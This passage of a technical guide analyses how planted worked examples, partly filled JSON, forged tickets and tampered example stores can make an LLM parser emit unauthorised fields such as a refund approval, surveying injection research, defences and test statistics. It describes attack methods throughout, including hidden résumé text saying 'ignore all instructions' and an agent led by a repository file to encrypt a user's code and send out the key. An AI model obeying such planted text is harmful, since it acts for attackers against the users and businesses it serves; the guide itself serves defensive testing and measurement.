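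PIAtlas has no single entry for partly filled structures. The closest is probably "pattern continuation", a sub-technique in the class Output Coercion. In pattern continuation, the text sets up a repeated pattern and the reply fills its last slot. An incomplete ticket made to look like data from the shop's system would also count as Structural Spoofing. Damianakis and Psounis assigned most of the attacks they labelled to several classes.

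### How common these forms are

Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 attack instructions and used a language model to label 8,663 templates from it. A template is an attack text with a placeholder for the attacker's specific request. Of these templates, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant. The first author also labelled a sample of 300 templates without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

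Structural Spoofing appeared in 35.3% of the benchmark templates and 75.6% of the competition templates. People who could adjust their attacks against a working defence evidently used false sources more than benchmark designers did. But the class also includes fake system messages, counterfeit tool results and several other techniques, so these percentages are upper limits for forged conversation turns. The labels do not distinguish sub-techniques, so there is no figure for worked examples.

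The closest thing to a count of forged conversation turns comes from a separate analysis, in which a computer grouped the benchmark templates by similarity. One group of 400 templates, about 9% of the benchmark total, consists mainly of fabricated dialogue combined with a command. All 400 come from the ASB benchmark, which combines five standard wrappers with 400 tool names. The group is therefore probably one piece of wording repeated 400 times, so its size is weak evidence of how often attackers forge conversation turns in practice.

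Instruction Manipulation appeared in 99.2% of the benchmark templates, but much of that figure comes from the labelling rules. The class includes worked examples and any text that fits no other class, and in most cases the placeholder counted as a plain command. The figure therefore doesn't show that nearly every attack needs a command. Because the corpus consists of commands in various wrappers, it can't show how well an attack would work without a command.

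Only 2,027 of the 148,514 distinct submissions to the LLMail-Inject competition (1.4%) achieved their objective, which was to make an assistant take an action despite defences. This is probably harder than adding one key to an object that the model is already writing, but the low rate is still a reason not to assume that any text resembling an example will work.

### Partly filled structures

Zenity Labs' *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents* deals with the third form. Researchers at Zenity, a security company, use "data-structure injection" for attacks that put JSON, XML or similar structures into a model's input to control what it writes next. They divide these attacks into three kinds. In schema exploitation, the attacker supplies part of a structure, and the model completes extra fields in an otherwise legitimate tool call. In argument exploitation, a value contains characters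 that break out of its field, so the program receiving it runs something extra. In workflow exploitation, the attacker supplies a whole sequence of steps, which the agent then follows.

Schema exploitation is the closest to the shop's problem. Zenity Labs attributes it to how models choose tokens. In ordinary prose, many words could come next, but after a field name and a colon in JSON, a value nearly always comes next. If the field is `refund_approved`, only a few values are plausible. An attacker who controls the structure just before the model's reply can therefore leave the model with very few likely continuations.

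This effect is weaker in a parser's prompt, because the end of the email, and usually a marker that opens the model's turn, separate the customer's unfinished ticket from the reply. The parser therefore starts a new ticket rather than completing the customer's. The unfinished ticket can still suggest that tickets have a fourth field, as one worked example would, and the missing value may make the field look like something the parser should work out.

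Zenity Labs reports proofs of concept against ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. To test the attacks, the researchers built artificial schemas, prompted several models to complete the missing values, and measured how often the completions were unsafe. The undated post gives no rates, trial numbers or model versions. It also gives no comparison with inputs that lacked the structure, so readers can't tell how many of the unsafe completions the structure caused. The task also differed from the shop's, since the researchers asked the models to complete missing values, while the shop asks its parser to record what a customer wrote.

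In the post's main demonstration, Cursor, a coding assistant running on a Grok model, read a file from someone else's code repository, then encrypted the user's code and sent the decryption key to a remote server. This shows how much damage an agent with broad access can do after reading an untrusted file, but it doesn't separate the effect of the file's structure from the effect of its other contents.

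*PhantomFill* (2026) provides better evidence that models tend to fill empty fields, although no attacker is involved. The experiment changed only the output format, and the inputs didn't contain the answer to the question. Models could respond in free prose, in JSON with a value that means there is no evidence, or in JSON with required fields and no such value. With the last format, the models made up an answer. The paper also warns that developers who reduce made-up answers through their prompts can lose that benefit when they switch to JSON.

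This finding applies directly to the shop's schema if the developer makes `refund_approved` a required field and forgets to allow null. Suppose the model would then choose true 10% of the time. The log-odds start at −2.2 instead of −4.6, and with the same invented effect of 1.2 per example, two examples in the email bring the probability to 55%. The customer needs two examples instead of four because the schema already forces the parser to write the field. The finding is only an analogy for an unfinished ticket inside an email, since *PhantomFill* varied the format the developer required, not the text the model had to read.

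Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, tested the effect of structure without explicit commands more systematically. The study describes 41 patterns in which a model goes from reading an input to acting on an intention that nobody stated. Some of the experiments test structural cues, such as text laid out like a form, with 100 trials each. Schwarz ran the trials between August 20 and September 10, 2025, on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and a small local model, Phi-3-mini. Each trial used a new session, and the commercial models ran with their providers' default settings.

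Schwarz distinguishes between inferring what an indirect input implies and producing output that looks ready to use, such as code or a plan. He found that models often produced such output without a command. In several of his settings, models that were better at inferring a hidden intention were also more likely to write something usable from it, though there were exceptions. If the same applies to parsers, a more capable model could be quicker to infer a fourth field from a few invented tickets. It might also be better at noticing who wrote the tickets, so greater capability could make it more or less likely to add the field.

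These experiments support the idea that structure can influence a model without a command. They don't show how often the shop's parser would output a field that the input's writer isn't allowed to set, because Schwarz didn't measure that. The models he tested are also much less advanced than current ones, and he describes his results as a snapshot of particular settings at one time.

However, his term "trust inheritance" is useful here. It means one component accepts another's output without checking it. The shop's payment software does this when it acts on `refund_approved`, so even a rare mistake by the model results in a payment.

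### False values in résumés

The best-documented attempts to manipulate a parser from outside aim to change the values in its output rather than add fields. Job seekers have hidden text in their résumés to make automated screening rate them more highly. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* describes cases that Akdemir and Levy identified at Indeed, the job site where they work. The applicants used very small white type that a recruiter wouldn't notice, mostly to tell the model to ignore its instructions and call the candidate excellent.

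Indeed was considering a language model that reads a résumé and a job description and gives a label from 0 to 4 for each of the employer's criteria. A 0 means nothing in the résumé suggests the candidate meets the criterion. The output had to match a schema, so a line hidden in the résumé could not add fields or produce a label outside that range, but it could still change a 0 to a 4.

Akdemir and Levy assembled 1,564 pairs of jobs and candidates, with 16,110 criteria to judge. Without manipulation, the model labelled about 34% of the criteria 0. They then inserted one of ten strings into the résumés, between the sections on work experience and education. Some strings were commands, including one disguised as a system message, while others appealed to pity or guilt. They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of 0 labels. They tested the ten strings on five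 OpenAI models with 24 ways of arranging and protecting the prompt, for a total of 1,200 experiments.

The model o4-mini resisted all ten strings without extra safeguards in the prompt, while the smaller gpt-4.1-mini did so only with them. So at least some of the strings must have worked on gpt-4.1-mini without the safeguards, even though every output matched the schema.

A false label of this kind is harder to catch than a wrong order number in Dana's ticket, because Indeed has no record of whether a candidate meets a criterion and would have to reread the résumé to check. An unauthorised `refund_approved` field should be easier to detect than either, since the shop's policy forbids that field, whatever its value, in every ticket that comes from a customer's email.

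The study also provides little evidence about examples. All ten strings were either orders to the model or claims about the candidate, and none contained invented résumés paired with high scores. A model that has learned to disregard text like "ignore all instructions", which appears in many known attacks, may still pick up a pattern from a few pairs that contain no instructions. Akdemir and Levy also tested only the numerical labels. They illustrate an attack that changes several fields of a larger record, but note that it is more complex than anything they evaluated.

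## Mismatched and altered examples in the developer's own prompt

A parser can also write the wrong fields because of examples the developer supplied. An example may suit a different kind of text, or someone with access to the example store may have changed it. Developers accept these risks because examples usually help, sometimes a great deal.

### How much examples help

Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, used a very small open model with 1.7 billion parameters to turn 300 American aviation accident reports into JSON. Each reply needed eight lists of concepts (such as events, hazards and human factors), supporting quotations and a list of causal relations. Adding one example to the prompt raised the number of replies that met every structural check from 29 to 160. Much of the difference came from basic failures. Without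 the example, 213 replies ran on until they hit the length limit, and only 71 contained JSON that the researchers' program could read.

SmolLM2 did worse with four examples than with one. When every prompt had the same four, 128 replies met all the checks, compared with 100 when software picked the four most similar to each report. This may happen only with very small models. On 35 of the reports, the larger Qwen3-8B met all the checks 34% of the time without an example, 74% with one, 80% with four fixed examples and 86% with four similar ones. On those 35 reports, SmolLM2 also did better with similar examples than with fixed ones.

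Current commercial models mostly fail less often. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 without constrained decoding. Each prompt contained the schema, and a program checked the reply and returned any error to the model for up to three more attempts. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, 878 of them from Claude Haiku 4.5. Failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Haiku.

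| Main fault in the reply | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| JSON wrapped in a Markdown code fence | 681 |
| Value outside a length limit | 263 |
| Identifier that breaks the required pattern | 126 |
| The schema itself instead of data | 38 |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 |
| Value outside a fixed list | 8 |
| Unreadable JSON | 1 |

A code fence is a pair of marker lines that chat interfaces use to display code. Every prompt told the model not to use one. After a program removed the fences, only 48% of the fenced replies passed, because most of the others also broke a length limit.

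Verma compared three prompts on Haiku 4.5 only. The plain prompt gave the schema and asked for JSON alone. The emphatic one added capital letters and a warning that the program would reject anything else. The third added a short example of a correct reply and the same reply inside a code fence, labelled incorrect. The failure rates were 64.9%, 52.4% and 50.0%, in that order, and the share of fenced replies fell from 49.0% to 33.9% and 25.0%. Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt is best, because the two variants had fewer than 200 attempts each, ran after the main batch and didn't use matched questions. The examples didn't address length, and length violations, including those inside fences, were about as common with them (36.9%) as with the plain prompt (37.8%).

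Those examples also contained two placeholder keys, `example_field` and `count`, which were not in any of the schemas. Verma's program ignored extra keys, so a reply that copied these two could still pass, and the results don't show whether models copy undeclared fields from an example. The raw replies are public, so someone could still check them for copied keys.

### Which fields the model fills

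The aviation study provides more direct evidence that examples affect which fields a model fills. Nanyonga and colleagues report precision (the share of the model's entries that were right) and recall (the share of the correct entries that the model found) for each list. We can work out how many entries the model made from these figures.

The single fixed example had empty lists for human, technical, environmental and contributing factors. With that example in the prompt, SmolLM2 made one entry in those four lists across all 300 reports, although human reviewers had found 769. Without an example it had made nearly 200 entries in the first three lists, even though most of its replies were unreadable. The pattern continues with four examples:

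| Examples in the prompt | Human factors in the examples | Human factors in the output | Environmental factors in the examples | Environmental factors in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 | – | 63 |
| One, fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four, fixed | 4 | 188 | 1 | 2 |
| Four, most similar | 2.15 on average | 48 | 2.03 on average | 49 |

The model apparently learned from the examples both how to write the lists and which ones to leave empty. The researchers caution that they didn't vary the categories independently, and the examples also differed in other ways. A larger model would probably rely less on one example and more on the instructions.

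For the shop, this supports the earlier assumption that examples without `refund_approved` make the field less likely. But an example without an order number could make the parser miss order numbers, and an example with an approved refund could make the reserved field more likely.

### Examples from a neighbouring category

An application that picks examples by similarity usually starts by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the new text's embedding, a, with each stored example's embedding, b, by their cosine similarity:

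cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The application puts the highest-scoring examples in the prompt. Some systems also give points for shared words, which helps with part numbers and other codes. Neither method accounts for who is allowed to set which fields.

Suppose the shop's example store also contains notes written by staff. One reads "Kettle lid cracked on arrival, order 47106, refund approved", and its ticket correctly has `refund_approved` set to true. When Dana writes about her kettle, this note may well score higher than a customer's email about a late delivery. The prompt then includes an approved refund in an example that closely resembles her case, and the parser may wrongly mark her refund as approved. This can happen without anyone attacking the system, and the schema can't prevent it because staff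 and customer tickets share it. The shop could avoid the mistake by searching only customer examples when the new text comes from a customer.

*DynaContext* (Yu, Stanley Paul and Mayer, 2026) deals with a similar problem in a system that reads suppliers' terse descriptions of electronic components. The right fields depend on the component, such as capacitance for a capacitor or on-resistance for a certain type of transistor. When the system has only the description, it first works out the category and then retrieves examples from that category. According to the paper, a similar-looking example from a neighbouring category can suggest the wrong fields or units, and too many examples can bring in distracting fields.

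They don't count how often this happens. They also supplied the correct category and schema in their tests, which left less room for such confusion than in real use. On 131 records from 13 categories, five retrieved examples raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 51.8% to 59.2% across eight models. Examples added less when an automatic optimiser had already improved the prompt, raising the score from 66.9% to 71.0%. Three or five examples worked best for six of the eight models. The company's earlier system, which used the same ten examples for every component, scored 54.0%, though with a different prompt.

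Similar examples can also mislead a model about the content of its answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models hard maths and science questions, each preceded by worked solutions to the most similar questions in a large collection. One worked solution lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths competition by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on science questions were smaller. When an example question shared much of its wording with the new one, the model often treated them as the same and copied intermediate steps or even the conclusion. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers removed the worked solutions before the model wrote its final answer.

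Long mathematical arguments are very different from support tickets, and similar examples helped in the tests of electronic components. But a parser could make the same kind of mistake by copying 47106 from the staff note into Dana's `order_id`. That error is more likely to go unnoticed if the two complaints are nearly identical.

### Deliberate changes to the examples

Research on tampering with examples began with models much weaker than today's. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced advICL, an attack that changes the text of the examples but not their labels or the input the model has to classify. The attacker must be able to edit the examples and see the model's next-token scores, but doesn't need access to the model's weights.

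The attack software first ranks the words in the examples by their influence on the correct answer. For each word, it tries inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or replacing the whole word, and keeps the change that most reduces the probability of the correct label. Each altered sentence must stay close to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The software continues until the model gives a wrong label or it runs out of changes to try. In one case, small changes such as "Rievr" for "River" made a model label an article about a footballer as one about an artist.

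The researchers attacked GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B on four classification tasks: film review sentiment, question type, encyclopedia article topic, and whether one sentence follows from another. An attack succeeded if it made the model mislabel an input it had classified correctly before. Against LLaMA-7B, the success rate on encyclopedia articles rose from 59.4% with one example to 97.7% with eight. On film reviews it rose only from 41.9% to 56.4%. More examples give the attacker more words to change, which may explain part of the rise.

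A second version of the attack looks for altered examples that work on many inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the model will read. With eight examples, it cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy on new encyclopedia articles from 78.6% to 21.7%, but on the sentence-pair task only from 63.9% to 57.7%. The main experiments include no defence, although the researchers call for safer ways to store, retrieve and verify examples.

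A hijacking attack from 2023 appends suffixes to the examples, and ICLPoison alters their text to disturb the model's hidden states (its activations). As with advICL, the attacker needs write access to the examples in both cases.

The advICL results show that small changes to an example's input can alter a model's answer even when the example's output is unchanged. We can infer little about extra fields from these results or those of He and colleagues, because the models could only choose among fixed labels. An attacker who wants a refund needs the output to contain `"refund_approved": true`. If they can edit the shop's example store, they could simply add that field to several tickets. They would have reason to use subtle misspellings instead only if a person or program would notice the extra field.

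### Difficult examples as protection

A developer might hope to make a parser more robust by showing it difficult inputs with their correct outputs. Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*. They had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, turn questions into SQL, a database query language. The questions came from two datasets, GeoQuery on American geography and Scholar on academic publications.

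The researchers altered the questions in seven ways without changing their meaning, for example by adding typing errors, rewording them or appending irrelevant phrases. Without examples, Codex correctly answered 57.1% of the original GeoQuery questions, 53.9% of those with typing errors and 31.9% of the reworded ones.

They then measured robust accuracy, the share of questions Codex had parsed correctly that it still parsed correctly after the alteration. Adding altered questions with correct SQL to the prompt made little difference:

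| Examples in the prompt | Robust accuracy, GeoQuery | Robust accuracy, Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 77.3% | 53.1% |
| The same plus altered versions | 77.3–78.5% | 52.8–56.6% |
| Twice as many ordinary examples | 78.7% | 56.0% |

The ranges cover the seven kinds of alteration. Doubling the number of ordinary examples did at least as well as altered ones in every case but one. The exception was reworded questions on Scholar, which raised robust accuracy to 56.6%. Variety among the examples appeared to matter more. On Scholar, ten examples chosen to differ from one another gave 62.6%, compared with 56.0% for ten random ones.

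Zhuo and colleagues tested changes that preserved a question's meaning, and none was designed to make Codex add something to its output, so their result is weak evidence about hostile emails. It does suggest that a few difficult examples won't make a parser generally robust, at least with a model of that period.

### Protecting an example store

Changing an example can alter the parser's output as much as changing the instructions, so it needs similar checks. A cautious developer can keep examples under version control, which records each change, who made it and the previous text, so even a one-letter edit shows up. A second person approves each change before the application loads it. If the application also logs which examples it put in each prompt, the shop can trace a false refund to a bad example, restore the earlier version and parse the affected emails again.

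Code can catch some problems so that reviewers don't have to find them all by eye. For instance, it can reject any example that pairs a customer's email with a ticket containing `refund_approved`. Before a release, the developer can parse a fixed set of emails with the old and new example stores and compare which fields appear. Testing each example separately isn't enough, because the application may combine it with different examples for each email.

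In DynaContext, Yu and colleagues let a result into the example store only after a person has accepted or corrected it. A second language model helps decide which results need human review, but its approval alone doesn't admit one. Code also rejects any field outside the schema, even if a retrieved example contains it. That check wouldn't catch a reserved field that is in the schema, such as `refund_approved`. The researchers didn't attack the store or measure how its quality changes over rounds of review.

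Their procedure also keeps the supplier's original description alongside the corrected output, so an outsider still writes the part of each example that advICL alters. A reviewer could easily miss such changes, since human annotators judged about 90% of the altered examples in the advICL study coherent, grammatical and fluent. But a supplier who can't see the model's scores would find it hard to construct such examples. A stored email that contains invented tickets is a more practical danger for the shop, since it could affect every later prompt that includes it. An employee can avoid this by writing a new email for the example instead of copying the customer's.

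## How the effect is measured

A developer who parses the same emails before and after changing the example store can see that some tickets differ, but needs a number to tell whether the parser has become less safe. The unauthorised-field rate is the share of parses that contain at least one unauthorised field:

U = k / n

n is the number of parses, and k is the number with at least one unauthorised field, so a ticket with two counts once. Where the schema requires `refund_approved`, that field counts only if its value is not null. Refusals and unreadable replies stay in n, but the developer should also report them separately, since a parser that failed on every email would otherwise look safe.

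The rate doesn't show why a field appeared. The parser may have added it because Dana asked for her money back, or because the developer designed the schema badly. The effect due to examples is therefore a difference between two rates on the same emails:

effect = U(examples with the extra field) − U(matched examples without it)

The two sets of examples should use the same invented emails and wording, and be about the same length in tokens. The `refund_approved` field makes a ticket slightly longer, so the developer can add a few words under `issue` in the other set.

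### Four versions of each email

A full test parses each email in four versions and keeps the rest of the prompt the same.

| Version | What the tester adds to the email |
|---|---|
| No examples | Nothing |
| Permitted fields only | Invented emails and tickets with `customer_name`, `order_id` and `issue` |
| Extra field | The same pairs, but each ticket also has `refund_approved` set to true |
| Plain request | A sentence asking the parser to set `refund_approved` to true |

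The version without examples measures the parser's ordinary error rate, which can be far from zero. In *PhantomFill*, one input was a viral post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies. When GPT-5.5 could answer in free text, it said there was no reply data 98% of the time. When the output format required a JSON field for sentiment, GPT-5.5 invented a value in all 40 trials. Allowing a model to give no answer didn't necessarily help. Under constrained decoding, five open models could always choose a token that meant "no answer", but they never chose it in 203 trials on the three fields where they made up values. A shop that allows null for `refund_approved` should therefore check that the parser uses it.

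Comparing the permitted-fields version with the email alone shows whether adding any examples, or just making the email longer, changes the tickets. This could happen, since Abram's nonsense words changed the form of many replies. The permitted-fields version may also produce `refund_approved` less often than the email alone, because examples without the field probably make it less likely. A developer who compared the extra-field version only with the email alone could not separate these effects from the effect of the extra field.

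Comparing the two sets of examples avoids that problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of mentioning a name. An undeclared key such as `account_credit` may appear only in the examples, and the model might write it just because it has seen it there. To check, the developer could add a version of the prompt in which the customer mentions the name in an ordinary sentence.

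The plain request, which contains no examples, tests whether the parser follows customers' instructions. If it does, an attacker doesn't need examples. If the plain request fails but the examples work, the parser is following the pattern in the examples rather than the customer's instructions. Yang, Na and Choi's experiment on web pages did not include a plain request.

### What to vary

Testing one set of examples measures the effect at only one point. The effect probably follows an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grows, so the developer should test several numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The developer should also test more than one wording, since the result may otherwise depend on a single invented ticket.

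Position and source also matter, and are easily confused. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn industrial documents, such as supplier quotes and safety data sheets, into structured records. They planted commands in 3,000 runs. The commands succeeded in 57.0% of runs when they were inside the document and 73.2% when they were at the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that models may give more weight to recent text. But a command at the end of the prompt also no longer looks like part of the supplier's document, so the comparison changed both position and apparent source. To test these separately in the shop's case, the developer could first move the same examples around within the email, then put them in the developer message, a retrieved example or an attachment.

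The field's plausibility may matter even more. In the same study, GPT-4o followed every command to replace a fact with a false one, but only 30% of commands to override its instructions. A Claude Sonnet model, whose version number differs between parts of the paper, followed 45% of the first kind and none of the second. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks more like a normal request. Commands to change the schema, the closest of their attacks to an undeclared field, succeeded 46% of the time against GPT-4o and 1% against Claude. None of their attacks used examples, but the differences are a good reason to test fields that vary in plausibility. For a complaint about a broken kettle, these could include `refund_approved` and the much less plausible `staff_discount`.

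### Accuracy on the permitted fields

The developer should also report how often `customer_name`, `order_id` and `issue` are correct, with and without the added examples, because a parser that returned an empty object for every email would be useless but still have an unauthorised-field rate of zero.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) recommends the equivalent measures for agents: the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share it completes during one, and the share of attacks that succeed. In one of the paper's tests, a detector cut successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 56% to zero. It also cut the tasks the agent completed without an attack from 52% to 7%, so reporting only the first result would have made the detector look much better than it was.

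A badly built test can make a model look less useful than it is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, sometimes replaced information the agent needed with the attacker's text. In one task, the injection overwrote the items and amounts on a bill the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could have completed it. Some scoring rules were also too strict and failed an agent that sent the right message if it also sent another one. After the researchers corrected both kinds of fault, GPT-4o's success rate under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. A test of the shop's parser should therefore add the invented tickets to Dana's complaint without removing any of its words.

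### Where to measure

The developer can look for the extra field in the model's raw reply or in the object that remains after validation, or look for its effect on what the payment software does. These checks can give very different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that examples lead the parser to write an extra field for 58 of 200 emails, and a filter then removes every key that isn't in the schema. The developer would find the field in 58 raw replies but in none of the validated objects.

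| Point of measurement | Undeclared `account_credit` | Reserved `refund_approved` |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reply | 58 | 58 |
| Object after the filter | 0 | 58 |
| Credit or refund paid | 0 | 55 |

The parser followed customers' examples 29% of the time, but a developer who counted `account_credit` only after the filter might conclude that it ignored them. The filter removed the field as intended, but the same behaviour could start to cost money if another team later reads the raw replies or adds `account_credit` to the schema for staff. The filter doesn't remove `refund_approved`, because that field is in the schema. The last two counts for `refund_approved` differ because three of the tickets had the value false.

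Constrained decoding can hide the behaviour even earlier, since it prevents the model from writing an undeclared key. To find out whether the model would have written one, the developer has to rerun the test without the constraint or examine the token probabilities. The raw reply is the right place to study how the model responds to examples, but the harm to the shop depends on the payments.

### When the scorer is wrong

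The program that counts fields can also fail. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, trained a small language model to read security logs and write several fields, including threat type and severity. They scored the same 50 replies with two programs. The model's accuracy on threat type was 0% under the strict program and 76% under the tolerant one.

The strict program searched for `THREAT_TYPE`, while the model wrote "Threat Type". The program ignored case but required the underscore, so it found no threat labels and marked all 50 replies wrong without raising an error. Severity served as a control. The model's heading for that field matched what both programs searched for, and severity accuracy was 58% under both.

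This explains the zero, but the 76% is less certain, because the tolerant program also converted detailed labels into broader categories, and Garware and Zisad didn't measure how often it accepted a wrong answer. Still, the choice of program would change how the small model compares with Claude Sonnet, which scored 88% under the tolerant rules without special training. The small model was 12 points behind under the same rules, but would have seemed 88 points behind if it alone had been scored with the strict program.

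In the shop's test, a search for `refund_approved` would miss `refundApproved` and "Refund Approved". If the payment software doesn't recognize those spellings either, the search counts refunds correctly but underestimates how often the model followed the examples.

A loose search has the opposite fault. Dana's ticket might correctly say, under `issue`, that she pasted in an old ticket with `refund_approved` set to true. A program that searched the whole reply for those words would wrongly count an unauthorised field. Watson and colleagues detected successful attacks by searching outputs for telltale text. In one of their examples, Claude wrote in a notes field that the document contained an attempt to change a price to 0.01 USD, and that Claude had used the real price instead. A search for "0.01" alone would count this as a successful attack. In another example, Claude's warning repeated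 the confidential reference number that the attacker wanted, so the leak was real.

A test's rules can also inflate the measured success rate. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), which is part of Damianakis and Psounis's corpus, an attack succeeds if the agent uses an attacker's tool. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmark added these tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them. When they let the agent choose from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, the success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

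A parser's output is easier to score than an agent's behaviour. Code can list every key in the JSON, at every level, and compare the keys with the permitted list, ignoring differences in case and punctuation. The developer should first test the code on a few hand-written tickets with known answers, then read a sample of real tickets, including some in which the code found no problems.

### How many emails are enough

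Suppose the shop tests 200 different emails, and the extra field appears in 58 tickets when the examples contain it and in 2 when they don't. The rates are then 29% and 1%, so the effect of the examples is 28 percentage points.

Another 200 emails would give somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much uncertainty this causes. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. *Let Androids Dream* (2025) gives the formula for the Wilson interval, a version that also works for rates close to zero:

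(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of emails and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval for 58 of 200 runs from about 23% to 36%, and the interval for 2 of 200 from about 0.3% to 3.6%. These intervals are so far apart that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Smaller effects need a more sensitive test. Each email appears in both versions, so the developer can compare its two results directly. This is a paired test, and it helps because some emails, such as Dana's, may be more likely to produce the field in either version. Suppose 57 emails produced it only with the extra-field examples, 1 only with the matched examples, 1 with both and 141 with neither. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test for results of this kind:

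χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With b = 57 and c = 1, χ² is 55² / 58, or about 52. If the extra field made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. The formula leaves out the 142 emails that had the same result in both versions, because they contain no information about a difference. To use the test, the developer must keep the result for every email, not just the totals.

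The formula is an approximation that needs enough emails whose results differ between the two sets of examples. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 emails differ. Suppose 6 of 200 tickets had the extra field with the first set of examples and 2 with the second, and only 1 email produced it with both. Five emails produced the field only with the first set, and one only with the second. Six tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time, so rates of 3% and 1% would be very weak evidence that the two sets differ in their effect.

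A result of zero is also uncertain. If the true rate were 1.5%, a test of 200 emails would still find no unauthorised fields about 5% of the time. The upper limit of the two-sided Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 1.9%. At a rate of 1.5%, someone who sent 100 emails would have about a 78% chance of getting the field into at least one ticket. A much larger test can set a much lower limit. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) gives a Wilson limit of about 0.04% for zero in 10,000.

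A score of zero means very little when there are very few items. Under the tolerant program, the small security model got every log wrong in three categories, but each category had only four logs. The Wilson interval for 0 of 4 has an upper limit of 49%. Garware and Zisad give 60%, which is the upper limit from an exact method.

These calculations assume that the emails resemble the ones the shop receives and that the results are independent. Parsing one email 200 times would show how much the model's output varies on that email, but little about how it handles others. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

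Arawjo mainly warns that when a language model is used as a judge, tests on its raw scores can produce false findings, even if the judge usually agrees with people. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" led to a result that looked highly significant but was entirely false. The shop can count keys without a judge, but it might want one to find sentences such as "Refund approved by the manager" under `issue`. In that case, Arawjo recommends having people label a sample and using their labels to correct the estimate.

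### What injection benchmarks score

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an existing benchmark, tests prompt injections and defences on 1,700 samples from 13 datasets. The tasks include answering questions, summarising, completing code and extracting information. Each attack plants text intended to make the model add a phishing link, promote a product, tell the user that access has ended, or report a technical failure.

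A language model judges whether the reply carries out the attacker's task. For the shorter texts, including the information-extraction set, it also judges whether the reply does the user's task, but it is instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct, so a ticket with the wrong order number could pass. With no attack present, the judge still marked 3% of the information-extraction samples as successful attacks because some of the attackers' tasks overlapped with the users', which is another reason to subtract a control. None of these scores measures whether an output contains a field that its author is not allowed to set.

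The platform provides little evidence about examples either. Geng and colleagues had GPT-5 write the attackers' tasks and required each one to be a direct instruction. Their "combined" attack includes fake completion, which presents the user's task as finished before giving a new command. This resembles one forged turn in a conversation more than a set of worked examples. *LocalAlign* (2026) doesn't include worked examples among the common hand-written attacks. It lists direct commands, orders to ignore earlier instructions, fake completions, special characters that break the prompt's structure, and combinations of these. *INFUSE* (2026) is larger, with 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, but it scores how agents behave on long tasks. Other benchmarks count disclosures of private data, which concerns who may read a field rather than who may set it.

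One test in PIArena comes close to an attack without a command. The planted text contained false information relevant to the user's question and didn't need to include an instruction. Without a defence, it led Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to the attacker's answer 81% of the time. Seven of the eight defences still let through between 44% and 82% of attacks. The eighth stopped nearly all of them, but its usefulness score was zero even without an attack. The false text changed an answer rather than adding a field, so the figures don't carry over to the shop, but they show that a defence against commands can fail when the planted text doesn't contain one.

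Most benchmarks also use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can change a text that fails. Geng and colleagues compared two fixed attacks with an adaptive one, in which another language model rewrites the planted text according to how the defence responded. The averages for Qwen3-4B across the 13 datasets include these:

| Defence | Direct command | Combined attack | Adaptive attack | Usefulness without attack |
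|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 11% | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| SecAlign++ | 4% | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |

On the fixed attacks alone, PISanitizer looks like a solution with almost no drawbacks, but the adaptive figures need careful interpretation. The attack software tries one rewrite after another until the judge reports a success, so 86% is the chance that at least one attempt worked. Some of those successes may be the judge's mistakes, since each new attempt is another chance for an error. The software also has access to the defended model's replies, whereas a customer of the shop would see only whether a refund arrived, though he could try as often as he liked.

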